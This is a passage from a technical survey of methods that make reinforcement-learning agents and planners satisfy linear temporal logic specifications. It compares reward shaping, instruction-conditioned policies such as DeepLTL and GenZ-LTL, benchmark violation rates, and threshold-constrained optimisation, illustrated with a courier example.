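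The formula is turned into a reward based on the automaton's transitions. Reaching a success state earns a large positive reward, and reaching a failure state incurs a large penalty. Any other change of automaton state counts as a subgoal and earns a small positive reward, while all remaining steps incur a small penalty. The later version keeps only the rewards for success and failure, set at 100 and −100. With such a reward, planning for compliance becomes an ordinary POMDP problem. In the courier example, with no task reward, the short route has an expected value of $0.8\times 100-0.2\times 100=60$ and the long route 100, so the planner chooses the long route and the courier never learns whether the short one has a hazard.

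Unlike the learners above, this is a planner. It uses a simulator to try out many possible futures from states drawn from its belief, and it prefers actions that have done well in those simulations. In the later version, the score that guides the simulations from history $h$ is

$$\hat{Q}(h,a)+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)}}+\beta\,\frac{N(h,a,e)}{N(h,a)}.$$

The first term is the average return of action $a$ so far. The second favours actions that the planner has rarely tried, where $N$ counts visits. The third is new and measures how often action $a$ led to $e$, the automaton move on the way to success. It is a bonus inside the search. Liu and colleagues call it a shaping term, but it isn't shaping in the sense of Ng, Harada and Russell. As simulations accumulate, it settles at a fixed proportion, whereas the corresponding term in the earlier version shrinks towards zero. Liu and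 colleagues warn that if $\beta$ is relatively large, the agent may violate the formula.

The main test was RockSample, a standard problem in which a rover knows where the rocks are but not which are good, and its sensor becomes less reliable with distance. One formula required the rover to pick up a good rock and then leave, and never to pick up a bad one. A second formula swapped good and bad. On the first task, an existing version of the planner with hand-coded hints for that task did about as well as the new one. On the second, its hints pointed towards the forbidden rocks, and with more simulations it drove around checking rocks without ever picking one up. The new planner approached a success rate of 1 on both tasks with 10,000 simulations.

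The gain in scale was larger. On an 11-by-11 grid with 11 rocks, Liu and colleagues report that their planner solved the problem within 2 hours, while an exact-model planner (SARSOP), given the same kind of formula but no subgoal rewards, had produced no policy after 96 hours. The later version reports success rates for four grid sizes. On grids with 3, 5 and 7 cells per side and the same number of rocks as cells per side, SARSOP succeeded in every run, and the new planner succeeded in 100, 100 and 99 per cent of runs. On the 9-by-9 grid, SARSOP found no policy within 24 hours, and the new planner succeeded in 96 per cent of runs. The new planner was faster but failed in a few runs, even though the penalty was as large as the reward for success.

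Liu and colleagues also connected the planner to a language model that translates commands such as "avoid 2nd Street while looking for a bank" into LTL, and tested the system on simulated street maps and, in the later version, on a real robot. On the street maps, the agent didn't know where the bank was, but it knew the streets, so it could always tell whether it was breaking the rule. RockSample was the only task in which the prohibition depended on something hidden. The planner had an accurate model of its sensor there, and without one its belief about which rocks were forbidden would have been wrong from the first reading.

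## Giving the formula to the agent as an instruction

With most of the methods described so far, a designer chooses the formulas before training starts, and a new formula means new training. This is impractical for a dispatcher who wants the courier to visit two customers today and three others, in a different order, tomorrow. The second approach is to train one policy that takes the formula as an input, in the hope that it will also follow formulas it has never seen. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, write the aim as

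$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\varphi\sim\mathcal{D},\;\tau\sim\pi|\varphi}\big[\mathbb{1}[\tau\models\varphi]\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a distribution over formulas, $\tau$ is a run of the policy under the instruction $\varphi$, and the bracket is 1 if the run satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. This is the satisfaction probability, averaged over formulas. It contains no task reward, and because it is an average, a policy can score well while failing on formulas that are rare in $\mathcal{D}$.

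Formulas have practical advantages over English instructions. A program can generate any number of random formulas and check whether a run satisfies them, so nobody has to write a separate reward for each. The parts of a formula also keep their meaning when they are combined, so a policy that has learned to reach green regions and to avoid blue ones has some chance of doing both at once.

The policy also needs a record of how much of the instruction the agent has carried out. For a single formula, the automaton state provides this. But "state 2" of one formula's automaton is unrelated to "state 2" of another's, so a policy for many formulas needs a different kind of record. The simplest is the unfinished part of the formula.

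### Formula progression in three steps

Formula progression, which Toro Icarte and colleagues used to find shared subtasks, produces this unfinished part. The rules for propositions, "next" and "until" appeared in the previous section. The remaining ones are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{prog}(\neg\varphi)&=\neg\,\text{prog}(\varphi), & \text{prog}(\varphi\wedge\psi)&=\text{prog}(\varphi)\wedge\text{prog}(\psi),\\ \text{prog}(\mathbf{F}\,\varphi)&=\text{prog}(\varphi)\vee\mathbf{F}\,\varphi, & \text{prog}(\mathbf{G}\,\varphi)&=\text{prog}(\varphi)\wedge\mathbf{G}\,\varphi.\end{aligned}$$

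For example, take a robot that moves between coloured regions under the formula

$$\neg(\textit{green}\vee\textit{yellow})\;\mathbf{U}\;\big(\textit{magenta}\wedge(\neg\textit{green}\;\mathbf{U}\;\textit{blue})\big).$$

The agent must reach magenta without entering green or yellow and then reach blue without entering green. Suppose it is in magenta at the first step, yellow at the second and blue at the third.

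| Step | Region | Formula after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | magenta | $\neg\textit{green}\;\mathbf{U}\;\textit{blue}$ |
| 2 | yellow | $\neg\textit{green}\;\mathbf{U}\;\textit{blue}$ |
| 3 | blue | true |

At the first step, the rule for "until" gives the disjunction of $\neg\textit{green}\,\mathbf{U}\,\textit{blue}$ and the original formula, which is included because the robot could visit magenta again later. Every sequence that satisfies the original formula also satisfies the shorter one, so the original can be removed. At the second step, yellow has no effect, although it would have made the whole formula false at the first step. A policy that receives the progressed formula needs no memory that the ban on yellow has ended, because yellow no longer appears in the formula.

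### LTL2Action

Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues published LTL2Action, an early system of this kind, in 2021. Before each action, the policy receives the state of the environment and the progressed formula. The formula is structured as a tree, with its main operator at the root and its propositions at the leaves. A graph neural network turns this tree into a single vector for the policy by repeatedly updating a vector at each node using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. The learner receives a reward of 1 when the formula progresses to "true", −1 when it progresses to "false", and 0 otherwise.

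Two of the test environments became standard in later work. In LetterWorld, an agent moves over a small grid of randomly placed letters and has to visit some and avoid others. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot with distance sensors does the same with coloured regions. Tuli, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games*, write that LTL2Action generalised well to unseen instructions similar in kind to those in training, including much larger ones. They also point out that it relied on correct labels and fully observable environments.

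Jackermeier and colleagues name two weaknesses. The policy has to learn from experience what "until" and "eventually" mean, since the network receives them only as symbols in a tree. The reward is also never positive for formulas that are not co-safe, such as the courier's original rule with its permanent ban on hazards, so a courier who delivers safely earns 0, the same as one who never leaves the depot.

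### Instructions in a text game

Tuli and colleagues applied the idea where the agent cannot see the whole state. They used TextWorld, a system for generating games in which a player reads descriptions and chooses from a list of permitted commands. The player sees only what the text describes, so the game is a POMDP. In their cooking games, the player starts with an instruction to check a cookbook, which contains a recipe, such as chopping and frying a red potato. The game awards a point for taking the potato, chopping it, frying it, preparing the meal and eating it, but not for opening the cookbook.

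Tuli and colleagues first examined GATA, an agent that Adhikari and colleagues introduced in 2020. GATA keeps a "belief graph" and updates it after every observation. In one version, the graph is a list of facts such as "apple needs cut", without the probabilities that a POMDP belief would have. In every setting Tuli and colleagues tried, GATA opened the cookbook in at most 3 of 20 test games, so in most games it never learned what to cook.

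They then trained GATA on games without the recipe, the advice to read the cookbook, or a hint about needing a knife, and its scores hardly changed. This alone is weak evidence that GATA could not use a recipe, because it had rarely looked at one. But in another test they forced GATA to open the cookbook on the first move, which put facts such as "apple needs cut" into its graph. It did no better than before, so it failed to use the instructions even when it had them.

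The original evaluation of GATA did not reveal this, partly because it measured only points. An agent can collect three of four points in every game without completing any. Tuli and colleagues therefore also counted completed games, arguing that starting a medical operation without finishing it may be worse than doing nothing.

Their own agent, LTL-GATA, keeps GATA's belief graph and adds formulas. A handwritten translator produces three kinds of instruction from the game's text:

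- $\mathbf{F}\,\textit{player-at-kitchen}$, in games with several rooms;
- $\mathbf{X}\,\textit{cookbook-is-examined}$;
- the recipe, as a list such as $\mathbf{F}\,\textit{potato-is-chopped}\wedge\mathbf{F}\,\textit{potato-is-fried}\wedge\mathbf{F}\,\textit{meal-is-consumed}$.

The recipe formula does not specify an order, and it leaves out auxiliary actions such as picking up a knife, which the agent has to learn by itself. The agent works through the instructions one at a time. Its network takes the progressed formula as input in the form of a string of words, along with the game text and the belief graph, and estimates a value for each permitted command.

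The belief graph also serves as the labelling function. Tuli and colleagues describe it as highly accurate, but its training data had no entry for having examined the cookbook, and they had to add one so that the second instruction could progress. Progression, bonuses and penalties all depend on the compliance this learned graph records, which may not match what happened in the game.

The reward combines the game's points with payments for compliance:

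$$R_{\text{LTL}}(s,a,\varphi)=R(s,a)+\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\varphi\text{ progresses to true},\\ -1 & \text{if }\varphi\text{ progresses to false},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A violation also ends the episode, so the agent loses whatever points it could still have earned. However, only the cookbook instruction can progress to false. "Eventually chopped" cannot be violated while the game lasts, so the penalty and the early ending apply only to the move on which the agent should open the cookbook. Opening it takes one turn, and the agent learns how to earn points. Complying with the instructions therefore also helps the agent earn task reward in these games.

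The same rewards and penalties would not make the courier comply. Under the weaker rule, "not hazard until delivered", and with a detector that reports the hazard, the short route has an expected value of $10+0.8-0.2=10.6$ and the long route $6+1=7$. If crossing the hazard also ended the trip before the reward on arrival, the short route would be worth $0.8\times(10+1)-0.2=8.6$. The courier would still take it and break the rule one time in five.

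Tuli and colleagues trained agents on either 20 or 100 games per difficulty level and tested them on 20 new games per level, with three repetitions. They found two errors in GATA's published learning code, one of which added the next step's reward to the wrong step. The corrected GATA performed considerably better and is the fairer comparison. On the level that requires both cutting and cooking, the original GATA collected almost 40 per cent of the points but completed almost no games. Dividing the percentage of games completed by the percentage of points collected gives about 0.60 for the corrected GATA and 0.82 for LTL-GATA, which also collected more points. LTL-GATA's advantage was smaller on the level with several rooms. Both agents often failed to find the kitchen, and an instruction to be there "eventually" does not specify how to reach it.

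LTL-GATA performed worse than the agents without formulas when it received the original formula at every step instead of the progressed one. The original formula still lists finished subtasks, which apparently made it worse than no instruction.

They also tried removing the rewards for compliance and the early ending. The agent continued to do well as long as one of the two was in place. When they removed both, which they tried on one level with 20 training games, the agent stopped opening the cookbook, even though it still had the instruction to do so as an input. It therefore never received the recipe formula, and its performance fell back to GATA's level. In this case, the agent followed the instruction only if a reward or the rest of the game depended on it.

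### Reach-avoid subgoals

Later systems return to automata, but convert the automaton states into descriptions that have the same meaning for every formula. They search for the routes that lead from the current state to acceptance, and turn each step of a route into a subgoal. A subgoal consists of labels to reach, which move the automaton along the route, and labels to avoid, which move it off. The coloured-region formula has only one such route, with the subgoals "reach magenta, avoid green and yellow" and then "reach blue, avoid green".

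In DeepLTL (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025), the policy receives the whole sequence of remaining subgoals. Training begins with easy sequences and gradually moves to harder ones. Since the sequences come from a Büchi automaton, the method also covers formulas over infinite runs, such as "visit blue and green again and again, and never enter yellow". LTL2Action cannot learn such formulas from its reward.

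In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) argue that DeepLTL can train only on sequences up to a certain length, so a longer formula gives it an unfamiliar input. Their method, GenZ-LTL, gives the policy only the current subgoal, so a formula of any length consists of familiar pieces. This also simplifies training, because the algorithm only has to sample a subgoal, let the agent pursue it, and sample another when the agent succeeds.

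The method also simplifies what the agent observes. Once the subgoal specifies which regions to reach and which to avoid, their colours no longer matter. If the robot has one set of distance readings per colour, the method passes on the readings for the colour to reach and merges those for all colours to avoid, keeping the shortest distance in each direction. "Reach blue, avoid green" and "reach yellow, avoid magenta" are then the same task for the policy. This works only if the observations can be separated by proposition, as in ZoneEnv.

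The larger change concerns the labels to avoid. Guo and colleagues argue that a negative reward for violations is ineffective when safety and progress conflict. Discounting can create this conflict even without a task reward. Suppose a learner earns 1 for reaching a region and −1 for a violation, with the discount factor of 0.998 that *SpecRLBench* uses for ZoneEnv. A safe path of 400 steps is worth $0.998^{400}\approx0.45$. A path of 200 steps with probability $p$ of a violation at step 100 is worth about $0.67(1-p)-0.82p$. The shorter path is worth more when $p$ is below about 0.15. The learner therefore accepts a considerable risk of violating the formula to save time, although the instruction includes no preference for speed.

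GenZ-LTL instead treats avoidance as a constraint. A function $h(s)$ is positive in states that violate the avoid part of the subgoal and at most zero elsewhere, and

$$V_h^\pi(s)=\max_{t}\,h(s_t)$$

is the worst value that policy $\pi$ encounters from state $s$ onwards. Where a safe policy exists, the agent should maximise reward subject to $V_h^\pi(s)\le 0$. Where a violation is unavoidable, it should make the worst value as small as possible. The training algorithm does not know in advance which states are which. It approximates the constraint with a penalty weight $\lambda(s)$ that it learns for each state, in contrast to the single compliance weight that a designer would choose by hand. The constraint is therefore strict as a definition, but the trained network satisfies it only approximately.

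When several routes lead to acceptance, the agent picks the subgoal with the highest $V_r-\lambda V_h$, where $V_r$ is the expected reward. If it doesn't complete the subgoal within a time limit based on the slowest successes in training, it tries another. The failed attempt does not violate the formula, because the agent has still avoided the forbidden labels. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can run out of subgoals even though the formula is satisfiable, because an earlier choice may have ruled out the only solution.

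In tests on four complex formulas in ZoneEnv, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 98 per cent of runs on average and DeepLTL in 87 per cent. On four simpler formulas, the rates were 99 and 91 per cent. GenZ-LTL, the safer policy, was slower on the simpler formulas, averaging 255 steps in successful runs against DeepLTL's 220. It was faster on the complex ones, where it needed 409 steps and DeepLTL 505, so compliance did not always take more time.

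The difference was greater when runs lasted ten times as long as in training. For one formula that requires the robot to keep returning to certain regions and never enter others, DeepLTL entered a forbidden region in 39 per cent of runs and GenZ-LTL in 7 per cent.

### Seeing past the next subgoal

A policy that sees only the current subgoal can reach it in a way that rules out the next one. Jackermeier and colleagues describe an agent that must achieve $a$ and then $b$, but can achieve $a$ by entering a room whose door locks behind it. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* includes a case with two rooms that look equally good for the first subtask, though only one permits the second. Methods that see only the next subtask have to guess between the rooms, so they succeed at most 50 per cent of the time.

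To test this at a larger scale, Jackermeier and colleagues changed ZoneEnv so that all green regions disappear once the robot enters a purple one. On the three tasks that require foresight, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 49, 65 and 51 per cent of runs. DeepLTL, which sees the whole sequence, succeeded in 88, 89 and 78 per cent. Their own method, StructLTL, succeeded in 94, 94 and 92 per cent.

StructLTL also gives the policy a sequence of subgoals, but writes each one as a short Boolean formula. Suppose there are four propositions, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and the automaton advances if the true ones are $\{a\}$, $\{a,b\}$, $\{a,d\}$ or $\{a,b,d\}$. DeepLTL uses this list of sets, while StructLTL compresses it to $a\wedge\neg c$ with a standard method from circuit design. This matters when many propositions can be true at once, because the number of sets doubles with each additional proposition. The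 network builds a representation of each formula from the representations of its propositions. An attention mechanism then adjusts the current subgoal's representation to account for later subgoals, and learns how much weight to give each one.

In a simulated warehouse, a robot carries crates and vases between regions, so it can be in region A with both a crate and a vase. Jackermeier and colleagues trained policies on subgoals that combined at most two propositions and tested them on combinations of three. Depending on the task, StructLTL succeeded in 77 to 97 per cent of runs and DeepLTL in 4 to 78 per cent. GenZ-LTL could not use its merged observations in the warehouse, and a version without them succeeded in 45 to 77 per cent of runs.

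The simplified GenZ-LTL did better than StructLTL on one warehouse task, succeeding in 93 per cent of runs compared with 80 per cent. On tasks in the modified ZoneEnv that needed no foresight, the full GenZ-LTL did about as well as StructLTL and usually took fewer steps. Which method is better therefore depends on whether the environment contains traps like the locked room, which a user may not know in advance.

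### Success and violation rates

*SpecRLBench* compares five of these methods under common conditions. It includes LTL2Action, DeepLTL, GenZ-LTL and two others: GCRL-LTL, which searches the automaton for a good sequence of subgoals with a rule of thumb, and RAD-embeddings, which learns a numerical representation of automata before the policy is trained. The test formulas fall into two groups. "Familiar" formulas come from the distribution used in training, and "unfamiliar" ones are mostly longer and more deeply nested. These are the results in ZoneEnv, in per cent of runs:

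| Method | Familiar: success | Familiar: violation | Unfamiliar: success | Unfamiliar: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58 | 21 | 4 | 40 |
| GCRL-LTL | 85 | 9 | 63 | 11 |
| RAD-embeddings | 92 | 6 | 69 | 15 |
| DeepLTL | 84 | 9 | 71 | 13 |
| GenZ-LTL | 98 | 1 | 96 | 1 |

The success and violation rates do not add up to 100 per cent, because in some runs the robot neither finishes nor enters a forbidden region before time runs out. On unfamiliar formulas, DeepLTL timed out in this way in 16 per cent of runs and LTL2Action in 56 per cent. A robot that never moved would usually have a violation rate near zero, so a low violation rate is informative only together with the success rate. If the user means the formula to hold by the end of the episode, as in LTLf, a run that times out also fails to comply.

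LTL2Action hardly worked on unfamiliar formulas in any of the three main environments, with success rates of 4 per cent in ZoneEnv, 1 per cent in the letter grid and 0 with a simulated robot arm. The policy had therefore not learned LTL in a general sense, though this may still be consistent with the good generalisation that Tuli and colleagues describe, which concerned formulas similar to those in training. On unfamiliar formulas, DeepLTL succeeded in 95 per cent of runs with the arm and 70 per cent in the letter grid.

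GenZ-LTL had the best success rate in all three environments on both groups of formulas. The same four researchers developed GenZ-LTL and the benchmark. In these environments, reaching one region does not make another disappear, so the comparison does not include the tasks on which Jackermeier and colleagues saw GenZ-LTL's success rate fall to about half. GenZ-LTL completed fewer tasks as the formulas listed more things to avoid, although it still had the lowest violation rate. The avoid part of a formula can therefore make the reach part harder, even for a policy that handles both well.

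Longer runs gave the methods more opportunities to break a rule. For formulas that combine a recurring task with a permanent ban, GCRL-LTL violated the ban in 44 to 46 per cent of ZoneEnv runs, DeepLTL in 32 to 34 per cent, and GenZ-LTL in 4 to 5 per cent. A violation rate measured over a short episode is therefore weak evidence of how often a robot that operates all day will break a rule. Even at 1 per cent per run, the probability of at least one violation in 100 independent runs is about 63 per cent.

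GenZ-LTL achieved the lowest violation rates in the benchmark, 0.00 in the letter grid and with the arm. Each figure comes from 100 runs of each of five trained policies. Even 500 independent runs without a violation would only show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 0.6 per cent for formulas and layouts like those in the test. There is no proof that one of these networks will follow the next formula a user writes, and the results on unfamiliar formulas show that compliance can depend heavily on the formula.

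The simulator also made the task easier by computing the labels from the true positions of the robot and the regions, so every agent received exact information about when it had finished a subgoal or broken a rule. When the benchmark's designers limited how far the agent could sense, or replaced the distance sensors with camera images, success rates fell and violation rates rose.

The agents also had no task reward. The environments give no reward by default, and all five methods trained agents with a reward of 1 for reaching a subgoal and −1 for entering a region they should avoid. A robot in these tests could gain only a shorter path by entering a forbidden region. The benchmark therefore does not measure how often a policy would break its instruction for extra reward, such as the 4 more that the courier gets by taking the short route instead of the safe one.

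## Requiring a minimum probability of compliance

The manager of a delivery service can often say how many violations are tolerable, for instance that at most one trip in ten may cross a hazard. It is much harder to say how many units of task reward a crossing should cost, yet a designer who adds a satisfaction bonus needs that number. The third approach uses the tolerance directly. The user sets a compliance threshold $p_{\min}$, and the agent looks for a policy that solves

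$$\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr(\pi\models\varphi)\ge p_{\min}.$$

Compliance above the threshold earns nothing extra, and no amount of task reward makes up for falling below it.

Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, argue for this separation with the example of a warehouse robot. Rules such as "always avoid hazardous areas" or "always return to a charging station when the battery is low" are easy to state in logic. Fuel efficiency and smooth motion are matters of degree, so they fit better into a reward. The separation also makes the solution independent of the units of reward. If the courier's earnings are measured in cents instead of euros, a fixed compliance weight has a hundredth of its former influence, while a threshold of 0.9 still permits the same violations.

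### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

Most algorithms for this problem turn the constraint into a price. They use the Lagrangian

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)+\lambda\big(\Pr(\pi\models\varphi)-p_{\min}\big),\qquad\lambda\ge 0,$$

where $\lambda$ is the multiplier. If a policy misses the threshold, the bracket is negative, and a large enough $\lambda$ makes $\mathcal{L}$ as low as one likes. If a policy meets the threshold, $\mathcal{L}$ is lowest at $\lambda=0$, where it equals $J(\pi)$. A policy that maximises $\min_{\lambda\ge0}\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$ therefore also solves the original problem, provided some policy meets the threshold.

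For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $-\lambda p_{\min}$ is constant, so the best policy maximizes the task reward plus a bonus of $\lambda$ for each run that satisfies the formula. Any method for ordinary rewards can find this policy. The multiplier works like the compliance weight, but nobody has to guess its value. The algorithm solves the problem for the current $\lambda$ and measures how often the resulting policy satisfies the formula. It then raises $\lambda$ if that frequency is below $p_{\min}$, lowers it if the frequency is above, and solves the problem again.

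### The courier at a threshold of 0.9

Suppose the courier must comply with probability at least 0.9. The short route complies with probability 0.8, which is too low. The long route always complies and earns 6. The courier can also choose between them at random. If it takes the short route with probability $x$, it complies with probability $1-0.2x$ and earns $6+4x$ on average. The threshold allows $x$ up to 0.5, so the best policy takes each route half the time, complies with probability 0.9 and earns 8 on average.

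This policy violates the specification with probability 0.1, the maximum allowed. That happens whenever violations increase the reward, so a user who sets 0.9 as a cautious lower limit should expect a compliance probability of 0.9, no higher.

With multiplier $\lambda$, the short route is worth $10+0.8\lambda$ and the long route $6+\lambda$. A solver chooses the short route when $\lambda$ is below 20 and the long route when it is above 20. At exactly 20, both routes and every mixture of them are worth 26, and subtracting $20\times0.9$ gives the optimal reward of 8. Because all these policies tie, the correct multiplier alone does not identify the 50–50 policy, and the algorithm has to combine several policies to find it. The multiplier is also the rate at which the achievable reward falls as the threshold rises, so raising the threshold by 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.2.

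The 0.9 probability is an average over the coin toss. If the coin comes up "short", that trip complies with probability 0.8, and everyone who lives near the hazard is exposed to the higher risk that day. If the user wants every trip to comply with probability at least 0.9, given the route the courier has picked, the courier has to take the long route and earn 6.

### Maximising compliance before reward

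A stricter version has no threshold. The agent first finds the policies with the highest possible satisfaction probability and then picks the one with the most task reward among them. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, write this as

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi^*}J(\pi),\qquad\Pi^*=\Big\{\pi:\Pr(\pi\models\varphi)=\max_{\pi'}\Pr(\pi'\models\varphi)\Big\}.$$

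Under the stricter version, the courier would take the long route. If only the short route existed, this version would still select it, with its 0.8 probability of compliance, whereas a threshold of 0.9 would rule out every policy. But the stricter version gives up any amount of reward for any gain in compliance. If a third route earned a reward of 9 and had a hazard once in a thousand trips, the courier would still have to take the long route for a reward of 6.

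Shah and colleagues credit Voloshin and colleagues (2022) with an exact method for optimising policies under general LTL constraints. The method applies to environments with discrete states and unknown dynamics, and assumes a lower bound on the transition probabilities. An assumption like this is useful because a learner that has never observed a transition cannot otherwise tell whether it is impossible or just rare.

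Shah and colleagues want a method that works with continuous spaces and neural networks. Their formulas concern infinite runs, so they use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and replace the satisfaction probability with a value $V_\pi$ that a learner can estimate. The agent receives a reward of $\gamma_\varphi^{\,j}$ on its $j$-th visit to an accepting state, where $\gamma_\varphi$ is a separate discount factor for the formula. The reward shrinks with the number of visits but not with the time between them, so a slow agent is not penalized. With $\gamma_\varphi=0.9$, a run that keeps visiting accepting states forever has a value of 9, and a run that stops after ten visits has a value of 5.9. With $\gamma_\varphi=0.99$, the values are 99 and 9.5. The discount factor must therefore be close to 1 for the value to distinguish clearly between runs that satisfy the formula and runs that eventually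 stop visiting accepting states.

They then maximise $J(\pi)+\lambda V_\pi$ and prove that a large enough $\lambda$ gives a solution to the strict problem. The proof assumes a gap: every policy outside the best set must have a value $V_\pi$ that is lower than the maximum by more than some $\epsilon>0$. If immediate rewards lie between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, two policies can differ in discounted task reward by at most $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$. A policy outside the best set loses more than $\lambda\epsilon$ through the second term, so it can't win if

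$$\lambda>\frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{\epsilon\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

The courier's two routes differ by 4 in reward and by 0.2 in satisfaction probability, and dividing the first by the second again gives 20. But this gap in probability exists only if the courier must always take the same route. A courier who takes the short route once in a million trips complies with probability 0.9999998, and rarer exceptions bring this arbitrarily close to 1, so no positive $\epsilon$ works. Shah and colleagues allow such randomised policies. The conclusion still holds for the courier, since any $\lambda$ above 20 makes the long route best, and Shah and colleagues describe the gap as sufficient but not necessary.

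They acknowledge that in practice one often doesn't know whether the gap exists, so they treat $\lambda$ as a setting to tune. One could raise it step by step until the agent satisfies the formula often enough. The strict constraint then applies only in the theory, and the trained agent maximises a weighted sum with a hand-picked weight.

### Why deep learners ignored the formula

A correct objective is of little use if the learner never receives the reward for satisfying the formula. In FlatWorld, one of Shah and colleagues' test environments, an agent moves around a plane with coloured regions. It must keep visiting red, green and yellow and never enter blue, and it earns task reward in small purple regions. The agent gets no reward for the formula until it has visited all three colours without touching blue, which an untrained agent will rarely do by accident, whereas it often runs into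 purple regions. The learner therefore gets better at collecting purple rewards and settles on behaviour that doesn't satisfy the formula, even if $\lambda$ is large enough to make compliance optimal.

Their remedy is CyclER (Cycle Experience Replay), which rewards progress through the automaton. Before training, the algorithm lists all the paths from the initial state to an accepting state, and all the routes from one accepting state to the next, which they call cycles. It leaves out any route with a detour that loops back to a state already on the route. After each episode, the algorithm scores every path and cycle, assigning a reward of $1/n$ to each transition the agent completed on a route with $n$ transitions. It then picks the route with the highest total and gives the agent those rewards retroactively.

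For example, suppose an agent in FlatWorld has visited red and then green when the episode ends. The automaton has three paths to acceptance in their example:

| Path to the accepting state | Reward for red, then green |
|---|---|
| all three colours at once | 0 |
| red, then yellow and green at once | 1/2 |
| red, then green, then yellow | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 |

The algorithm picks the last path. The yellow and green regions do not overlap, so the second path is impossible in this environment. The designer doesn't need to know this, because no agent will complete that path and earn its full reward.

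The agent receives a reward for each transition only once until it reaches an accepting state, so it cannot collect rewards by going back and forth. The policy also receives a record of which transitions have already been rewarded, since its future rewards depend on this. Shah and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the new rewards still satisfies the formula with approximately the highest possible probability.

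For harder environments, CyclER adds a graded measure of how close the agent is to the next transition. It rewards the change in this measure, whereas Adalat and Belardinelli's monitor rewards the current value of such a measure. Under CyclER, a courier who stands outside the customer's door would receive no further reward for staying there.

The main comparison is with LCER, an earlier method that rewards the agent only at accepting states but reuses experience more efficiently. The tests included FlatWorld and two simulated robot environments. In Zones, the robot must keep visiting four coloured regions, and hazard areas slightly reduce its task reward. In Buttons, it must keep pressing two particular buttons without touching moving obstacles, and bonus regions increase its task reward. The table shows the average number of visits to an accepting state per run, followed by the task reward.

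| Training method | FlatWorld | Zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 visits, 45.3 | 1.8 visits, −27.8 | 2.6 visits, 30.4 |
| LCER | 0.0 visits, 103.4 | 0.0 visits, −3.8 | 0.0 visits, 118.8 |
| LCER without task reward | 0.8 visits, 30.8 | 0.0 visits, −2.7 | 0.6 visits, 13.2 |

In FlatWorld and Buttons, LCER made some progress on the formula once the task reward was removed, so the task reward had been interfering with learning to satisfy it. In Zones, removing the task reward made no difference, because the learner never found an accepting state. Two other methods based on graded satisfaction also failed to reach an accepting state in Zones and Buttons, although they did maximise their own versions of the reward.

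Shah and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ in FlatWorld. At values of 100 and 200, the agent completed no circuits on average and earned a task reward of about 63 and 70, respectively. At 300 it completed 2.0 circuits and earned 37, and at 400 it completed 2.1 and earned 34, so the agent that complied earned about half as much. As with the courier, behaviour changed abruptly at a critical weight, here between 200 and 300, and hardly changed beyond it.

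These figures come from the best policies found during training, with $\lambda$ tuned separately for each baseline. They count visits to accepting states in runs of limited length and do not measure the probability of satisfying the formula. An agent that averages two circuits may still enter the blue region on some runs, or on the third circuit. CyclER clearly helps a deep learner take the formula into account, but the experiments do not show how close the resulting policies come to the highest possible satisfaction probability.

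### Finite-state controllers

This assumes that the agent observes the state of the environment and of the automaton. When it doesn't, a policy can act on the belief, but there are uncountably many beliefs, and the best policy may need unlimited memory. A finite-state controller avoids both problems by storing only which of a few internal states it is in. At each step it receives an observation $o$ and, depending on $o$ and its internal state $g$, draws an action $a$ and a new internal state $g'$ with probability $\omega(g',a\mid g,o)$. For example, a courier might have the internal states "outbound" and "returning" and switch from the first to the second when it sees the customer's door.

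The advantage is that the controller and the environment together form a Markov chain, a process that moves between finitely many states with fixed probabilities and has no choices left in it. Its states are the pairs $(s,g)$, and

$$\Pr\big((s',g')\mid(s,g)\big)=\sum_{o}\sum_{a}O(o\mid s)\,\omega(g',a\mid g,o)\,T(s,a,s').$$

Every finite Markov chain eventually enters a recurrent class, a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. Linear algebra gives the probability of ending up in each class. This makes finite-state controllers attractive for formulas over infinite runs, where satisfaction depends on which events keep recurring.

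### What Ahmadi, Sharan and Burdick constrain

*Stochastic Finite State Control of POMDPs with LTL Specifications* (Ahmadi, Sharan and Burdick, 2020) uses stochastic finite state controllers to follow LTL formulas. Bramblett and Srivastava cite the paper as an example of setting a minimum satisfaction probability, but its abstract describes maximising that probability. The paper's algorithm solves an optimisation problem that does not exactly match either description.

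The method first translates the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has one or more pairs of state sets called Avoid and Repeat. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits Repeat states infinitely often and Avoid states only finitely often. For the courier's rule, Repeat would contain "done" and Avoid would contain "violated". Deterministic Rabin automata can also express formulas such as $\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{G}\,b$, "eventually $b$ forever", which no deterministic Büchi automaton can. For this formula, Avoid contains the automaton state for "$b$ is currently false". A robot that has not yet reached $b$ has to pass through that state, but it still satisfies the formula if it eventually stops doing so.

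Ahmadi and colleagues then build the product of the POMDP and the automaton. The controller receives the same observations as before, which do not include the automaton state. Connecting the controller to the product gives a Markov chain. A recurrent class of this chain is good if it contains a Repeat state and no Avoid state from the same pair. The satisfaction probability is the probability that the chain ends up in a good class.

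Maximising this directly is difficult because the classes themselves change whenever the controller gains or loses a possible transition. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore solve a substitute problem. They divide the internal states into a transient group, for the period before the robot has settled down, and a steady-state group, from which the controller can't return to the transient one. The substitute has the following objective and constraint:

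- The controller maximises the discounted number of visits to Repeat states, counting only visits made in a steady-state internal state.
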